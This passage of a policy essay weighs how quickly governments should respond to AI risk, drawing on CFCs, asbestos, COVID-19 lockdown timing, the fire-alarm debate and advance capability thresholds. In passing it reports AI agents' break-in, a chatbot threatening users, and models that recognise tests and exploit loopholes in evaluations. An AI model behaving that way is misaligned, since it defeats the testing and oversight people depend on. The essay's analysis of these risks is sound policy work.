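| CFCs, from the early warning to the phase-out in developed countries | 22 years | 2048 |
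| Mesothelioma, from the early warning to the first British asbestos ban | 26 years | 2052 |

Only the swine flu programme was fast enough to meet a danger that arrives in three years, at the end of 2029, and it was a response to a false alarm. Putting a law into effect could take up most of that time. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A law with a similar delay would have to pass within about a year to be enforceable by the end of 2029.

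These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they count from 2026 and recognition of AI risk began earlier. By the end of 2024, a bare majority of AI researchers already put the risk at 10% or more. Ozone scientists had reached a comparable point by 1976, 11 years before the treaty, and the same interval for AI would end in 2035. Governments can also act very quickly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Two days after the survey closed, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though the order covered only that company and lasted less than three weeks.

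The date of AGI may also be the wrong deadline. Some dangers could come earlier, because a system could help someone make a dangerous germ without being able to do an accountant's job. A system that was good enough at every job but cost 20 times as much as a person wouldn't count as AGI under the definition, but a government or a criminal might be willing to pay for it. The danger could also come years after AGI, once people had put such systems in charge of factories or weapons, or it might never come. The forecast also includes a recognition lag, because it gives the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If the panellists take two years to agree, an AGI they recognise in 2039 will have existed since 2037.

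### COVID-19 and the price of a week

A single deadline is a poor model for a growing danger, because every day of delay adds to the harm. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of three days, a three-week delay allows seven doublings and makes the epidemic 128 times as large.

The COVID-19 epidemic in the United States grew nearly that fast in March 2020. Reported cases rose from 33,404 on 22 March to 139,061 on 29 March, a doubling time of 3.4 days, though wider testing probably explains part of the rise.

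Specialists were slightly behind at first and then caught up. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe weekly surveys of about 19 infectious disease modelers from mid-February to mid-May 2020. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of the cases reported by the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When cases double every three days, a forecast of half the true number is only three days behind. The experts took about a month to correct their forecasts, which is far shorter than any recognition lag in the earlier cases but was still a long time for that epidemic.

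The group's estimates of its uncertainty were more useful than its central forecasts. Its 90% range for weekly cases contained the true number all 13 times. On 16 March it gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and the total was 336,802. A minister who read only the central forecast would have prepared for too small an epidemic, without knowing that the group thought more than 250,000 deaths quite likely.

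Other experts were too confident. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, note that the case counts of 22 and 29 March both fell outside the 80% ranges that American experts had given in mid-March. They also surveyed 140 British statisticians, modellers, doctors and epidemiologists in April. The median forecast was 30,000 British deaths by the end of 2020, but the official count was 75,346. Each expert also gave a range meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36% of the ranges did. Members of the public did worse, with a median forecast of 20,000 deaths and only 10% of ranges containing the answer. In a German survey in mid-March, ordinary people estimated how many Germans would die of COVID-19 that year, and the number of deaths passed their median estimate 16 days later.

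Several teams have estimated how shifting the first COVID-19 lockdown by a week would have changed the death toll. According to *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, the first wave killed about 48,600 people in England. It would have killed 25,600 if the lockdown had begun a week earlier, and 132,800 if it had begun a week later. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and that England would have needed only 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. In Italy, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 12,800 deaths, or 44%, according to *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation of the Lockdown in Italy*.

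*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) simulated the spread of the virus between American counties and also found that earlier measures would have made a large difference. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, which reviewed a draft, objected that the study treated all the measures as one package and that its result applied mainly to dense cities.

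These models assume that people would have obeyed the same rules equally well a week earlier, before they had seen hospitals fill up. Studies that compare what actually happened in different places don't need that assumption, and one found a much smaller effect. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* found that American counties that adopted measures a day earlier had about 1.9% lower mortality. Over a week that comes to roughly 13%, compared with 44% to 47% in the models of Italy and England. The effect may be smaller because many people were already staying at home before the order came. Acting earlier clearly lowered mortality, but the famous estimates of how much may be too high.

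Comparing AI with COVID-19 requires measuring delay in doublings instead of days. If some harm from AI doubled every six months, a delay of three and a half years would multiply the harm as much as three weeks did at COVID-19's pace. The comparison fails for an AI system that suddenly escapes control, because there might be no rising curve to watch. COVID-19 forecasts also improved within a month, probably because forecasters could check them against new case counts every day, whereas nobody publishes a daily count of near-disasters at AI companies.

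### Is it better to wait for evidence?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Asbestos fits this description closely. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can later reverse where possible.

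Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't take a side or recommend policies.

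The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, covered evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, disclosed five months after the report, fell well short of that scenario but was relevant evidence. A government relying on the yearly review would have had to wait until 2027 to see it assessed.

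Some researchers and politicians think the burden of proof should lie with those who want new rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before taking "highly committal" measures. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing law until people understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill, he said policy must rest on empirical evidence and science.

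In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased towards showing that AI is safe. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and many depend on money from the industry. A good safety record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of failure, there would be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so those flights were weak evidence of safety.

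Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about *what* developers may do from rules about *how* they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone bans, but argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind of rule at once, because such rules help governments gather evidence. They list 15 of these rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the EU had adopted most of them at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

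The argument for requiring disclosure is the most useful in the debate, because it removes much of the dilemma between acting early and waiting for evidence. A rule that makes a company report its accidents does little harm if the danger proves imaginary. It would also have helped Selikoff, who could not get the asbestos company's records. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies made such calls dishonestly, but people who doubted the swine flu programme in 1976 also said there was too little evidence of danger, and they were right. Disclosure will not settle every dispute either, since two groups can read the same incident report and disagree about what it means, as geologists did about shocked quartz.

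### The argument about the fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, rejects the usual assumption that people waiting for evidence will know it when they see it. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a form. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

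Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI would work in this way, because people could always explain it away. After a computer won at chess, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. He also argued that experts would not see when the decisive advance was close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

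Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, doubts that even fire alarms work this way. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, the group stayed seated while a fire alarm rang. She argues that people more often respond to danger gradually. Someone mentions a smell, someone else agrees, a third person goes to look, and each makes it less embarrassing for the next to worry. Scientists and governments dealt with ozone depletion and the early risks of genetic engineering without a single moment that convinced everyone. She agrees that embarrassment delays action, but doesn't think it prevents it.

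Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. An official who is in no danger writes a rule that everyone must leave when the bell rings, so people can later leave without seeming frightened. A person can do the same for herself by saying in advance which event would make her act.

Grace is probably right about how concern spreads, but her examples offer little reassurance if time is short, since the gradual process took 13 years to produce the ozone treaty. An essay recorded for the LessWrong Curated Podcast takes a middle position. It predicts that there will probably be no strong agreement about dangerous AI until it poses a meaningful annual risk of destroying humanity, and that the world might respond badly even then.

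In July and September 2026, employees and heads of AI companies said publicly what many researchers had already said in surveys. This made it far more acceptable to call for a slowdown. As Grace had suggested, the change in who was willing to speak had more effect than any single technical result. But, as Yudkowsky had predicted, people still disagreed about the evidence of danger, including what the July break-in and METR's November report meant.

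The events of 2026 give neither writer much more support. Yudkowsky had also written that very late in the process a flood of alarming results might unnerve even sober people, while others went on disagreeing. Grace expected concern to build up until AGI arrived. Both accounts allowed for a year like 2026, and it was about equally likely under each (a likelihood ratio close to 1). We could tell the accounts apart by whether governments agree on binding measures before or after AI does great harm, but governments have not yet done so.

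### Acting now

The case for immediate binding limits follows from the timing condition. Given the panel's dates, each year of waiting adds nearly two percentage points to the chance that a 13-year response comes too late. If a late response raised the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), a year's delay would add about 0.09 points to that chance. If the catastrophe killed 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, that increase would amount to roughly 700,000 expected deaths. Very few regulations do as much harm.

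The best objection to the calculation is that it assumes a response begun now would work. Lawmakers who don't yet understand a danger may regulate the wrong thing. Many proposals single out AI models by the computing power or money used to develop them. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer. A limit on the size of the initial training run would miss part of that progress. It might also burden harmless models, convince voters that someone had dealt with the problem, and stay in force for years, as the American restrictions on food irradiation did.

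An adjustable measure, like the one in the ozone treaty, reduces this risk but does not remove it. The parties could easily tighten the treaty's timetable because CFCs were the same chemicals in 1990 as in 1987. AI regulators, by contrast, would have to keep redefining what they regulate. Casper and colleagues therefore defend computing-power thresholds only for rules such as registration, where a mistake means that a company fills in an unnecessary form.

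### Committing in advance to a threshold

A government or company can instead decide today what it will do if a test shows that AI has reached a certain level of capability. Grace describes this kind of plan as an alarm that people can build. Astronomers had such an alarm for asteroid 2024 YR4, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 AI companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. A plan can take effect without proof of harm. That year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not *rule out* that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Under this approach, the company has to show that a model is safe. Deciding in advance also avoids an argument when the company most wants to sell the product.

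A threshold is useful only if the time between crossing it and the danger is longer than the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out. People can easily set one too late. Many local officials waited for a first COVID-19 case before acting, but *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US* calculates that by the time a county reported one, it already had at least a 50% chance of a growing epidemic. AI can also reach a threshold sooner than expected. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

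A more serious weakness is that the whole plan depends on the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test could pass every test and leave people feeling safer than if there had been none. Most of the companies' plans are also voluntary, and a company that writes its own threshold can usually rewrite it. Outside auditors and legal force would help with that, but not with models that behave differently when tested.

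### Building capacity and waiting

The most cautious course is to prepare now and delay limits until the evidence is better. Governments would hire specialists, require companies to report incidents, protect vital systems and work out how countries could check that others had slowed down. The employees of AI companies who signed the July statement wanted roughly this. Preparation shortens the time it takes to make decisions and carry them out. Most of it would be worth having even if the danger from AI proved small, because securing hospitals and power stations also protects them from ordinary criminals.

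But a government may have the capacity to act and still not use it, as the case of asbestos and Britain's factory inspectors shows. A government that has promised only to prepare can always say that it needs a little more evidence, and ministers who have paid for a research institute may feel that they have already acted. If the danger is three years away, a government can't spend two years building capacity before it starts discussing how to use it.

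Yudkowsky takes a test for this position from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in 30 years, nobody would think it reasonable simply to wait. Anyone who wanted to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what people should start doing and how long before the landing. Those who want to wait on AI should be able to do the same. A government that needs one year to pass a law and two to put it into effect must begin by the end of 2036 to be ready at the end of 2039, or by the end of 2026 to be ready at the end of 2029.
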